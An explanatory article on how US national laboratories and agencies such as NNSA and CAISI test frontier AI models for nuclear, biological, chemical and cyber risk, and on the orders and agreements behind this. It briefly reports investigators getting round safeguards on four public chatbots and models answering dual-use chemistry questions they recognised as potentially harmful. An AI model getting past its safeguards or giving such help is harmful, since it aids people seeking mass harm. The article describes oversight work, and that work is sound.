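# Government national laboratories as testers of AI models for catastrophic risk

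## What is a national laboratory, and what does it mean to test an AI model for catastrophic risk?

A national laboratory is a research centre that a government owns or funds to do long-term work in its interest. In the United States, the term usually means one of the 17 laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE), three of which design nuclear weapons. Since 2024, some of these laboratories and other government bodies have tested commercial AI models for catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model causes, or helps cause, mass harm, chiefly through nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical or cyber means or through loss of human control. Most of the models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported an early case, in which DOE's nuclear weapons agency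 had been probing Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear information since April of that year.

### Who owns the laboratories and who works in them

The system of national laboratories grew out of the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project designed and built the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Afterwards the government wanted to keep control of fissionable material and still draw on university scientists and industrial firms. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024), it chose to own the sites and have contractors manage and operate them, an arrangement DOE still uses with few exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) adds that contractors are exempt from many federal restrictions on pay and hiring, which makes it easier to recruit and keep scientists. The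 contractor may be a university, a non-profit body or an industrial firm. The council of laboratory directors, NLDC (2021), lists one laboratory that the government runs itself, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

Most people who work at a national laboratory are employed by a contractor, not the federal government. A physicist at Los Alamos, for example, works for Triad National Security, LLC, the company that runs the lab under contract. In 2024, the Department of Energy (DOE) had about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees across all its sites. A model test attributed to "the government" may therefore well have been run by a contractor's employee under federal supervision.

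The contracts carry unusual rights and duties that matter for AI testing. *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the federal purchasing rules, gives such a centre access to more government and supplier data than a normal contractor would see, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, the centre must act objectively and independently, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it. It may work for others when the private sector cannot do the job, but the government does not intend it to use its privileged access to compete with private firms. Contracts run for up to five years, and agencies can renew them repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service noted that in 2021 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still operating under a contract from 1964.

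Most of the 17 laboratories have little to do with weapons. DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research, oversees ten of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states, matter most for AI testing. The Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit for Congress, describes these three as primarily responsible for nuclear weapons design. Los Alamos also employs biologists, and in 2024 it announced a laboratory trial with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Researchers at another laboratory, Pacific Northwest, used Claude to imitate cyber attacks on a simulated water treatment plant, which Anthropic presented as help for defenders rather than as a measurement of risk.

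### The agencies around them

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories, is responsible for nuclear weapons, and develops adversarial tests of AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyber threats to the power grid, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of DOE, runs the weapons programme and oversees the three weapons laboratories. It also leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole US government, according to DOE's *AI*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, is the government's main contact for AI developers on testing and leads unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals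 intelligence agency, has a centre for AI security that works with CAISI. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models.

CAISI's name has changed twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute until NIST (2025) announced its conversion. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the new wording did not change the legal definition. The center's earlier assessments keep the earlier names.

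### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations consist of fixed questions with known answers. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to draw harmful output from the model. A full evaluation of a dangerous ability follows roughly the same steps either way.

The testers begin by choosing a harmful task. "Building a weapon" is too vague to score, so they break it into steps and concentrate on those where people usually fail. Performing the real task would often be dangerous or illegal, so they substitute a harmless one that calls for similar skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) planned its trial with OpenAI around such proxy tasks and materials. When testers use a substitute, someone has to argue that skill at it carries over to the real task.

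Next, the testers need a suitable version of the model. The public version has safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that are meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A refusal reveals almost nothing about what the model knows, and anyone who gets round the safeguards can use the abilities they were blocking. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that government investigators did this in less than 12 hours on each of four public chatbots. Testers who want to measure ability therefore prefer a version without safeguards. If the model is closed, meaning that the company keeps its trained parameters to itself, only the developer can supply that version. If the questions are secret, the model also has to run on a computer system cleared for secrets. Axios reported that Anthropic believed its work with NNSA was the first use of a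 frontier model in a top secret environment.

Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. A model that fails on the first phrasing of a question may succeed on the tenth, or after the testers give it a search tool, worked examples or more time. Testers who stop too early will report that the model is safer than it is. A success on a sound test shows that the model has the ability, but a poor result is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because testers can never rule out a better method that they did not try. Scores can also be too high if the test questions have circulated on the internet and ended up in the model's training data, so some testers keep their questions unpublished.

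Testers still have to compare a model's score with what people can do without the model, since an answer that any search engine would return adds little danger. Suppose 50 volunteers attempt a task with the internet alone and 10 succeed, while 15 out of another 50 succeed with the internet and the model. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher with the model, at 30% instead of 20%, but with groups this small, chance alone could produce that gap. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 27. The testers would need more than 140 people in each group for a 10-point gap to exceed the margin of error. Every trial with human subjects faces this sample-size problem, because volunteers with the right background are scarce and their time is expensive.

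The last step is to judge the results. Someone must decide whether the answers are right, which is hard when a model writes fluently about a procedure that would fail in practice. Los Alamos National Laboratory noted that earlier experiments on biological threats had examined written tasks rather than laboratory work. Someone must also decide whether the measured gain is large enough to matter. That depends on how many people might attempt the harm and how bad it would be, which test scores don't measure.

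### Ability, safeguards and uplift

Reports about "testing AI for danger" often run together three different measurements.

A test of ability measures what a model can do. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI, is mainly this kind of test. Its research lead gives the example of how to synthesise a protein, an ordinary request whose method could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the set and that they were right about half the time, with the best at around 67%.

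Testing safeguards means checking whether the protective measures work. They should block help with building a bomb while still allowing help with nuclear engineering coursework. Anthropic and NNSA tested a classifier, an automated system that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones, by running hundreds of artificial prompts of both kinds through it and comparing its labels with the correct ones. Such a test has to count both missed threats and false alarms, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every bomb-maker but also every legitimate user.

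Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other sources alone, such as the internet. Measuring it directly requires human subjects. A harmless test would ask two groups of beginners to carry out a standard laboratory procedure, one group with the model and one without, and compare how many finish it correctly. The result depends on what the group without the model can use. FedScoop defines uplift as help beyond the user's existing knowledge, and by that definition a good textbook also gives uplift. The same model would show less uplift when compared with a group that has internet access than with a group relying only on what it already knows.

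The three measurements can lead to different conclusions about a model's danger. A model with no safeguards poses little danger if it can't provide useful information. A very capable model may give a beginner little uplift if the hard part of the task is manual skill. Scale's research lead described DualChem as a study of how much uplift a novice could get, but the models answered questions with no novice present, so uplift can only be inferred from the results. The exercise did test safeguards, and found that models that recognised a question as having possible harmful uses still answered it in most cases.

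### What each side holds

Neither developers nor governments can do all of this alone. Developers control the models, including unreleased versions. They can switch off safeguards, and they have records of what users ask. Governments have classified information, staff cleared to handle it, and facilities that no AI company has.

The problem is most acute for nuclear weapons. If a model produces a detail of a weapon design, a company's own staff cannot tell whether it is correct. An expert at Livermore might know at once but could not tell them why, because US law treats such information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The company also could not assemble a substitute for the expert's evidence from published sources. The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992, and according to GAO, US weapons scientists rely on computer models, laboratory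 experiments and data from past underground tests.

Anthropic said it went to NNSA because this sensitivity made the risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. NNSA supplied examples at a classification level that it could share, and Anthropic generated test cases from them without handing over real conversations.

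The case for a national laboratory is weaker in other fields. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological or chemical test is in the scientific literature, and universities employ people who can grade the answers. Private security firms know a great deal about hacking. The American division of work partly reflects this. NNSA leads on nuclear and radiological risk, while NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives that centre the lead on unclassified evaluations, with a stated focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A laboratory may still have something to add in those fields, such as experience with dangerous pathogens or a realistic copy of an industrial control system, but it has to show this case by case. Expertise alone doesn't give a laboratory the job, because its contractor works under the direction of a federal sponsor.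 When Los Alamos announced its trial with OpenAI, it cited a White House executive order as the source of the task.

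## Who has told the laboratories to test AI models?

Presidents have instructed the laboratories through the Secretary of Energy. Joe Biden gave the two main instructions, in a 2023 executive order and a 2024 national security memorandum, and Donald Trump has withdrawn both. Trump's June 2026 memorandum gives the Secretary several jobs in AI security, but its public text contains no order to test companies' models for nuclear risk. NNSA, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme, can still carry out such tests, but it no longer has a public instruction from the president to do so.

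Almost everything in these documents directs government officials rather than developers. If a president tells NNSA to set up a testing programme, its officials must find staff, write questions and prepare a secure computer. But the company that owns a closed model doesn't have to cooperate, and NNSA can't test the model until it does. NNSA can test open-weight models without the developer's help, because anyone can download their trained parameters. To require access to closed models, the government would need a legal power over the company, and a president can't create one merely by instructing his own agencies.

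### Executive Order 14110

Los Alamos traced its trial with OpenAI to Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. He gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to develop a plan for tools to evaluate AI models and for testbeds (controlled environments for running tests). The Secretary also had to carry out the plan as far as the law and available money allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to cover model outputs that could amount to nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy security threats.

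DOE's tools also had to assess what AI systems would probably soon be able to do, and DOE had to develop guardrails to reduce the risks it found. Biden allowed the work only to guard against these threats, which made some sense because DOE also designs nuclear weapons. The instruction did not mention the national laboratories, so the Secretary of Energy could decide who would do the testing. In a related task, the Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had to consult DOE's experts.

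One part of the order did bind companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training activities, security measures and red-teaming results. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. But companies only had to report on tests they had already run, and did not have to give DOE their models or let the laboratories test them.

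### The agreement between Energy and Commerce

Order 14110 gave overlapping tasks to several departments. Two of them, the Department of Energy (DOE) and Commerce, divided responsibility for evaluations in a *Memorandum of Understanding* whose last dated signature is from 22 August 2024. DOE agreed to lead both classified and unclassified evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats. Commerce agreed to lead unclassified evaluations for most other threats, including chemical, biological and cyber threats and loss of control.

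The agreement between the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Commerce gave both departments a role in chemical and biological testing. DOE would perform classified and unclassified evaluations, while Commerce would lead the unclassified ones. DOE's announcement of the agreement that October, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), named classified chemical and biological evaluations as a main focus.

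Under the agreement, laboratory staff take part in the work at the direction of DOE or NNSA, within the terms of their employers' contracts to run the laboratories. DOE offered Commerce access to its supercomputers and, for people with the right clearances, its classified testbeds. It would also brief cleared Commerce staff on the results of classified tests.

Commerce took on the job of negotiating access to AI companies' models for both departments. The experts on nuclear weapons therefore depended partly on another department for models to test, but companies did not have to negotiate separately with each agency.

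The agreement is legally weak. The departments stated that it created no binding obligations between them, and they committed no money to it. Either can leave with 30 days' notice. Otherwise, it expires in August 2029, five years after it took effect.

The agreement's weakness has made it less dependent on any one president. The departments mentioned Order 14110 as background but based the agreement on standing laws that govern DOE and NIST, so it did not automatically end when Trump revoked the order.

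### The 2024 national security memorandum

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which turned DOE's general task into a specific programme for NNSA. Section 3.3(f)(iii) gave DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, 120 days to "seek to develop" a capability to test AI models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk. This wording required DOE only to try, so it could have complied without completing the capability.

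Biden was much more precise about what the capability should include. NNSA needed computer systems that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests using Restricted Data, the legal term for nuclear information that is secret from its creation. It also had to build automated evaluations, update them regularly, and provide an interface for human experts to red-team models. Finally, it had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for moving government-owned, open-weight and company-owned models into its facilities quickly and securely.

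The deadlines for this and related work ran into the following summer.

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | DOE, through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid testing for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Develop rapid classified testing for offensive cyber threats |
| 22 April 2025 | DOE | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model |
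| 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Pursue preliminary voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release |
| 22 May 2025 | DOE, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations |
| 21 July 2025 | DOE | Send the president a first report on nuclear and radiological evaluations |
| 21 July 2025 | DOE | Set up a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests |

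DOE had to finish each nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model at a suitable classification level. It had to test the model largely as it came and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material). Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the original version does not readily show, so the tests would have covered some of the abilities a determined user could bring out.

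DOE had to report to the president every year, summarising each evaluation, recommending any corrective action and judging whether its own methods were adequate. The recommendations had to cover steps to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data, because a model's output may reveal a secret if it contains a real design detail. Every agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI models, including DOE, had to share the results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

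The chemical and biological work was at an earlier stage. DOE and its partners first had to decide which classified evaluations were worth doing, and how to stop anyone mistaking them for weapons development. A test of whether a model can improve a pathogen may look from outside like research on improving it.

None of this required developers to give NNSA their models. The White House described both the AI Safety Institute's unclassified testing and other agencies' classified testing as voluntary, and the institute's target of two models depended on companies' cooperation. The 30-day limit on a nuclear evaluation began only once NNSA had the model. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations, which the developer could decline to follow.

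### What changed in 2025

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, before any of those deadlines, and revoked Order 14110 the same day through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). This ended the instructions to DOE on evaluation tools and testbeds and to Commerce to make companies report their red-teaming results. The reporting requirement was the only obligation this series of documents placed on developers.

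The 2024 memorandum was a separate document and stayed in force for another 16 months, so NNSA's deadlines came due under a president who had not set them. It is hard to tell from public sources whether NNSA met them, because its reports went to the White House. The Department of Energy continued to claim on its website that it led nuclear and radiological testing and had a coordinating role in assessments of chemical and biological threats.

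On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that his department's AI Safety Institute would become CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He presented this as a break with the past and complained that the government had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Much of the testing role carried over. CAISI would be industry's primary point of contact in the government, a role Biden had already given the institute, and it would lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. The Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its examples no longer included system autonomy, which Biden had listed. CAISI also gained a larger role in assessing foreign models. Nuclear risk was not on CAISI's list, but CAISI had to coordinate with DOE and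 other agencies.

*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which set out the White House's broader policy in July, recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It argued that because American models lead the field, the risks in them today are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This gives a government a reason to test a model even if it trusts the company that made it.

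That part of the plan mentions DOE only as one of several agencies that should recruit leading AI researchers. Elsewhere, the plan (reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) gives the department a share in developing the science of AI measurement and the job of investing in testbeds with the National Science Foundation. Those testbeds are mainly for bringing products to market in fields such as agriculture and health care, so their purpose differs from that of the testbeds Biden ordered.

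The plan set no deadlines for evaluations and presented its measures as recommendations. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, but that count does not show how far model testing had come. The plan also recommended that agencies identify existing memoranda and interagency agreements that unnecessarily hindered AI, and revise or repeal them. Such a review would cover agreements like the one between DOE and Commerce, though that agreement does not obviously hinder AI.

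### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), referred to here as Memorandum 11. Section 3(f) rescinds the old memorandum, including its instructions to NNSA, and its "associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and blamed it for ideological mandates and dependence on single suppliers, neither of which concerns testing AI models for nuclear risk.

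The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers. The provision closest to the old testing programme is section 4(c), which gave the Secretary of Energy and three other officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships are meant to help protect the companies' most advanced technology, including from distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of another model's answers. They may include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, shared threat intelligence and joint security research.

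In that setting, a red-team exercise would most naturally mean a mock attack on a company's defences. The wording may be broad enough to include a test of the weapons information a model can provide, but it does not require one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also summarised the provision as work with industry to make data centres and advanced AI technologies more secure.

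The Secretary's other jobs have less to do with testing AI models for catastrophic risk. He has to help plan computing facilities for national security agencies, including a test range for their uses of AI, and help set up exchanges through which they can share data and models. He must also develop uses of AI in national security through the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump created in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) to apply AI to research at the DOE laboratories. Memorandum 11 calls for standard testing methods, but it assigns that task to the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and to the Director of National Intelligence. These methods appear to be meant for systems that national security agencies use themselves.

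Trump's memorandum does not mention CAISI, and he did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce. Biden's 2024 memorandum had made the institute the main contact for developers, but that designation ended when the memorandum did. CAISI's role now rests on Lutnick's 2025 statement and the Action Plan.

The government may have secretly instructed NNSA to test AI models for nuclear risk. Trump called for a classified annex to Memorandum 11 by 3 September 2026, and such testing would be an obvious subject for it. Biden's 2024 memorandum also had a classified annex, but he put the order to NNSA in the public part. Outsiders could therefore read what NNSA had to do and by when, which they can't do now.

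NNSA still has the authority to test. Trump left intact the powers that agencies have by law, and DOE remains responsible for nuclear weapons and the secrets about them. NNSA had also begun testing Claude in April 2024, six months before Biden signed his memorandum. The agreement with Commerce probably survives too, since the departments signed it before the memorandum existed and it can hardly count as guidance issued under it. But no published presidential order requires NNSA to test any longer, so an administrator could move the testing staff to other work, or take six months over an evaluation, without breaking one.

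The new documents also did not restore a duty on companies. Three days before Memorandum 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. However, requiring a company to suspend access is different from requiring it to submit a model for testing, and the Congressional Research Service did not identify the legal power behind the suspension order.

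### The money

Presidents can give agencies tasks, but only Congress can appropriate money to pay for the work. Biden made DOE's 2023 plan for evaluation tools depend on available appropriations, and Trump attached the same condition to Memorandum 11.

The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes an award of $28,372,000 to NNSA, starting in December 2025. The Fund pays for improvements to federal agencies' computer systems. Only one of the project's three parts concerns AI testing. Another helps automate FireGuard, which supplies agencies with wildfire intelligence, and the third moves a tool for assessing radiological accidents from desktop software to the cloud.

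The AI part is meant to let NNSA build, deploy and test models for nuclear security. The Fund does not give a separate figure for it. An equal split of the award would give it about $9.5 million, some of which would pay for building and deploying models. By April 2026 NNSA had committed $7,788,750 of the whole award, or about 27%.

The Technology Modernization Fund justified the award by saying that NNSA's limited infrastructure for AI development "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Biden had told NNSA to seek rapid evaluation by February 2025. NNSA had been working on Claude since 2024, so it could evidently test models, but when the project began in December 2025 it could not yet do so at the speed he had wanted.

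NNSA can also use its regular appropriations to pay its staff and the laboratories for testing AI, so the award may not be its whole budget for that work. The Fund's figures do not show how many people do the testing.

### Who is responsible for each risk

The table shows the situation in early October 2026 and lists CAISI under the name it had until September. In every row, testing a closed model before release still depends on the developer's cooperation.

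| Risk | Responsible body | Legal basis | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA, for DOE | DOE's general legal powers; the 2024 agreement with Commerce; formerly the 2024 memorandum | Public presidential order rescinded in June 2026; the agreement runs to August 2029 unless a department leaves; any order in the classified annex is secret |
| Chemical and biological, unclassified tests | CAISI leads; DOE also performs tests | Commerce statement of June 2025; the 2024 agreement; supported by the Action Plan | CAISI's role continues under voluntary agreements |
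| Chemical and biological, classified tests | DOE, with help from other agencies | The 2024 agreement; formerly the 2024 memorandum | Orders for a roadmap and a pilot project rescinded; only the non-binding agreement remains in public |
| Cyber, unclassified tests | CAISI | Commerce statement of June 2025; the 2024 agreement; supported by the Action Plan | CAISI's role continues under voluntary agreements |
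| Cyber, classified tests | NSA, with other agencies | Executive Order 14409; formerly the 2024 memorandum | Order in force; review voluntary for companies |
| Autonomy and loss of control | CAISI | The 2024 agreement; formerly the 2024 memorandum, for autonomy | Non-binding agreement only; not among the examples in the Commerce statement |

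## How is a partnership set up, and what access does it give?

Testing a closed AI model in the United States requires the developer's consent, so each test begins with an agreement. Companies have made these agreements in three ways. Anthropic dealt directly with NNSA, and OpenAI worked with a single laboratory, Los Alamos. Five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed agreements with CAISI, which brings in experts from other agencies.

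### Anthropic and NNSA

NNSA started testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and, during the same pilot programme, moved on to its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic introduced that June. According to Axios, Anthropic used an existing partnership with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA's staff could then question the model in a secure environment until the pilot ended in February 2025.

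Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been publicly available for about five months when Axios described the pilot in November 2024. NNSA's findings on that model therefore probably came too late to affect its release, though they could still shape the safeguards on it and on later models. Anthropic did not publish the findings because they were sensitive, but it said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

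After a year of this red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, and Anthropic used the list to build its nuclear classifier. This let the company use the agency's judgement without seeing the secret information behind it.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the testing the national laboratories did, or whether a weapons designer from Livermore or Los Alamos ever questioned Claude. Anthropic credits "NNSA staff" with the red-teaming and mentions unnamed national laboratories as partners in building the classifier.

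A direct arrangement like this one gives a developer access to the people who know the secrets, but only for the risks the agency handles, so NNSA could not have told Anthropic much about hacking. Other developers also have to start their own talks with NNSA, although Anthropic said it would share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body.

### OpenAI and Los Alamos

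In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would work with Los Alamos to study how well GPT-4o and a still-unreleased real-time voice system could help people with physical tasks in a biology laboratory. Both experts and novices would attempt harmless procedures. Los Alamos's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the work there.

OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos National Laboratory provided technical expertise and designed the experiment, according to the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). Los Alamos funded the work through Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a programme for research of its own choosing.

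Volunteers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, presumably the GPT-4o system in OpenAI's announcement, but they found it distracting and it gave poor guidance on the equipment. The researchers switched to o1, a reasoning model that volunteers used through text. The final trial included no experts, only ten laboratory employees with no experience of such work, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025).

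Their paper appeared 17 months after OpenAI's announcement. They concluded that such trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new AI system. A partnership with one laboratory may therefore be better for developing a testing method than for deciding whether a company should release a particular model.

All four authors work at Los Alamos, and they thanked two OpenAI employees for technical help. They also reported faults in OpenAI's product, which suggests that they had some freedom to publish. But the announcement and the paper don't set out the terms of the agreement, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had a right to review the paper or ask for changes. Beyond this trial, Los Alamos has said that it worked with OpenAI on assessing o1's reasoning, and it uses the company's models in its own research.

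### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

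The institute had measurement specialists but needed other agencies' secure computers and knowledge of weapons. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Ten of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories also joined. The members agreed to develop new evaluations and conduct risk assessments and red-teaming together, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

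Pacific Northwest, one of the ten laboratories, sent research psychologist Jessica Baweja and the head of its investment in generative AI. Baweja described the job as evaluating models before their release and helping determine whether people could use them for harm (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024)). Neither is a weapons specialist by title, so a laboratory's membership doesn't necessarily mean that its weapons designers are testing models.

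By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. The institute created it to carry out Biden's 2024 memorandum. Trump has since rescinded the memorandum, but the agencies can keep working together.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total counts evaluations rather than models, and CAISI did not say how many took place before release.

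NIST's announcement does not name the models, but it gives enough of the terms to show how an unreleased model would probably be tested. The developer gives CAISI access, often to a version with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI runs its own unclassified evaluations and invites members of the taskforce to take part. If a question requires secret information, the agreement allows testing in a classified setting, where NNSA would lead on nuclear risks. The evaluators give feedback, and the developer decides how to respond.

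A laboratory that joins in this way doesn't need its own agreement with every company, but it has to work within the terms that CAISI negotiated. If CAISI obtains a model for only two weeks, for example, the laboratory's experts must finish their testing in that time.

### The legal instruments

A national laboratory needs a legal basis for working with a company, and at most laboratories the contractor that runs the site signs the agreement. Four types of agreement matter most here. A *cooperative research and development agreement* (CRADA) covers joint research. Under a *strategic partnership project*, an outside party pays a laboratory to do work. A *memorandum of understanding* usually records the parties' intentions without binding them, and a *nondisclosure agreement* protects confidential information.

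The entries for the first two come mainly from *Guide to Partnering with DOE's National Laboratories* (Furey, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2016). The entries for the other two describe common practice, since the parties can write their own terms.

| Instrument | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who may publish | Who may withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRADA | The two sides share the cost, or the company pays it all | Each side can claim its own inventions; the company can negotiate an exclusive licence to the laboratory's | The parties can keep new data confidential for up to five years | Depends on the individual agreement |
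| Strategic partnership project, with private money | The company pays the full cost | Generally the company | Often the company decides, because it can keep the data confidential indefinitely | Depends on the individual agreement |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually each side covers its own costs | Usually left to a later agreement | Usually left to a later agreement | Usually either side, after giving notice |
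| Nondisclosure agreement | Usually nobody | Each side keeps its own information | Neither side may reveal the other's protected information | Either side can end the talks, but the duty of secrecy normally continues |

The rules on data matter more for AI testing than the rules on inventions, because an evaluation rarely produces anything to patent. It produces questions, transcripts and scores, and the data rules affect whether anyone outside the agreement will see them.

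The Department of Energy's *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2016) requires a company in a CRADA to collaborate in the research, not just pay for it. An AI developer could do this by having its engineers help adapt the model for the test. The five-year limit on confidentiality is short compared with the limits on many trade secrets but long for AI, since the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the data lost its protection.

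DOE also requires closer supervision of classified work. Its contracting officers can approve a general scope for routine CRADAs in advance, which means the laboratory doesn't have to seek approval for each project. They can't do this for classified work, so a CRADA for a classified test of an AI model's nuclear risk would need individual approval.

Paid work gives the company more control. Furey and colleagues explain that a private US sponsor can often keep the resulting data confidential permanently. An AI developer could therefore pay a laboratory for a test, learn that its model gives dangerous help and keep the result from the public. It could also publish a reassuring result and say a national laboratory had produced it. Classification rules would still apply to any secrets in the data.

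DOE lets a laboratory sell work in this way only if the work draws on the laboratory's special facilities, equipment or staff and does not compete directly with private firms. A test that uses weapons designers' knowledge would easily qualify, but a set of ordinary chemistry questions might not, since private companies such as Scale AI already write them.

In a variation called an Agreement for Commercializing Technology (ACT), the contractor that runs the laboratory acts as a private business and takes on some financial risk. It can charge a fee on top of the laboratory's costs. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about ACT* says the department made these agreements permanent in 2017, after a pilot at six laboratories that included Livermore and Pacific Northwest. If such an agreement were used for an AI evaluation, the contractor could profit from the company whose model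 its staff were judging.

DOE already has a different arrangement for scientists who use its research facilities. They typically pay nothing if they are expected to publish their results, and they pay the full cost if they want to keep the results private. The same principle would suit AI testing, although it could not apply to classified findings.

### Which instruments the partnerships used

The type of agreement is public for only some of these partnerships. Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding with the AI Safety Institute in 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these as not legally binding. NIST called the 2026 arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI simply "agreements". It did not disclose terms on payment, ownership, publication or withdrawal when it announced either set of agreements.

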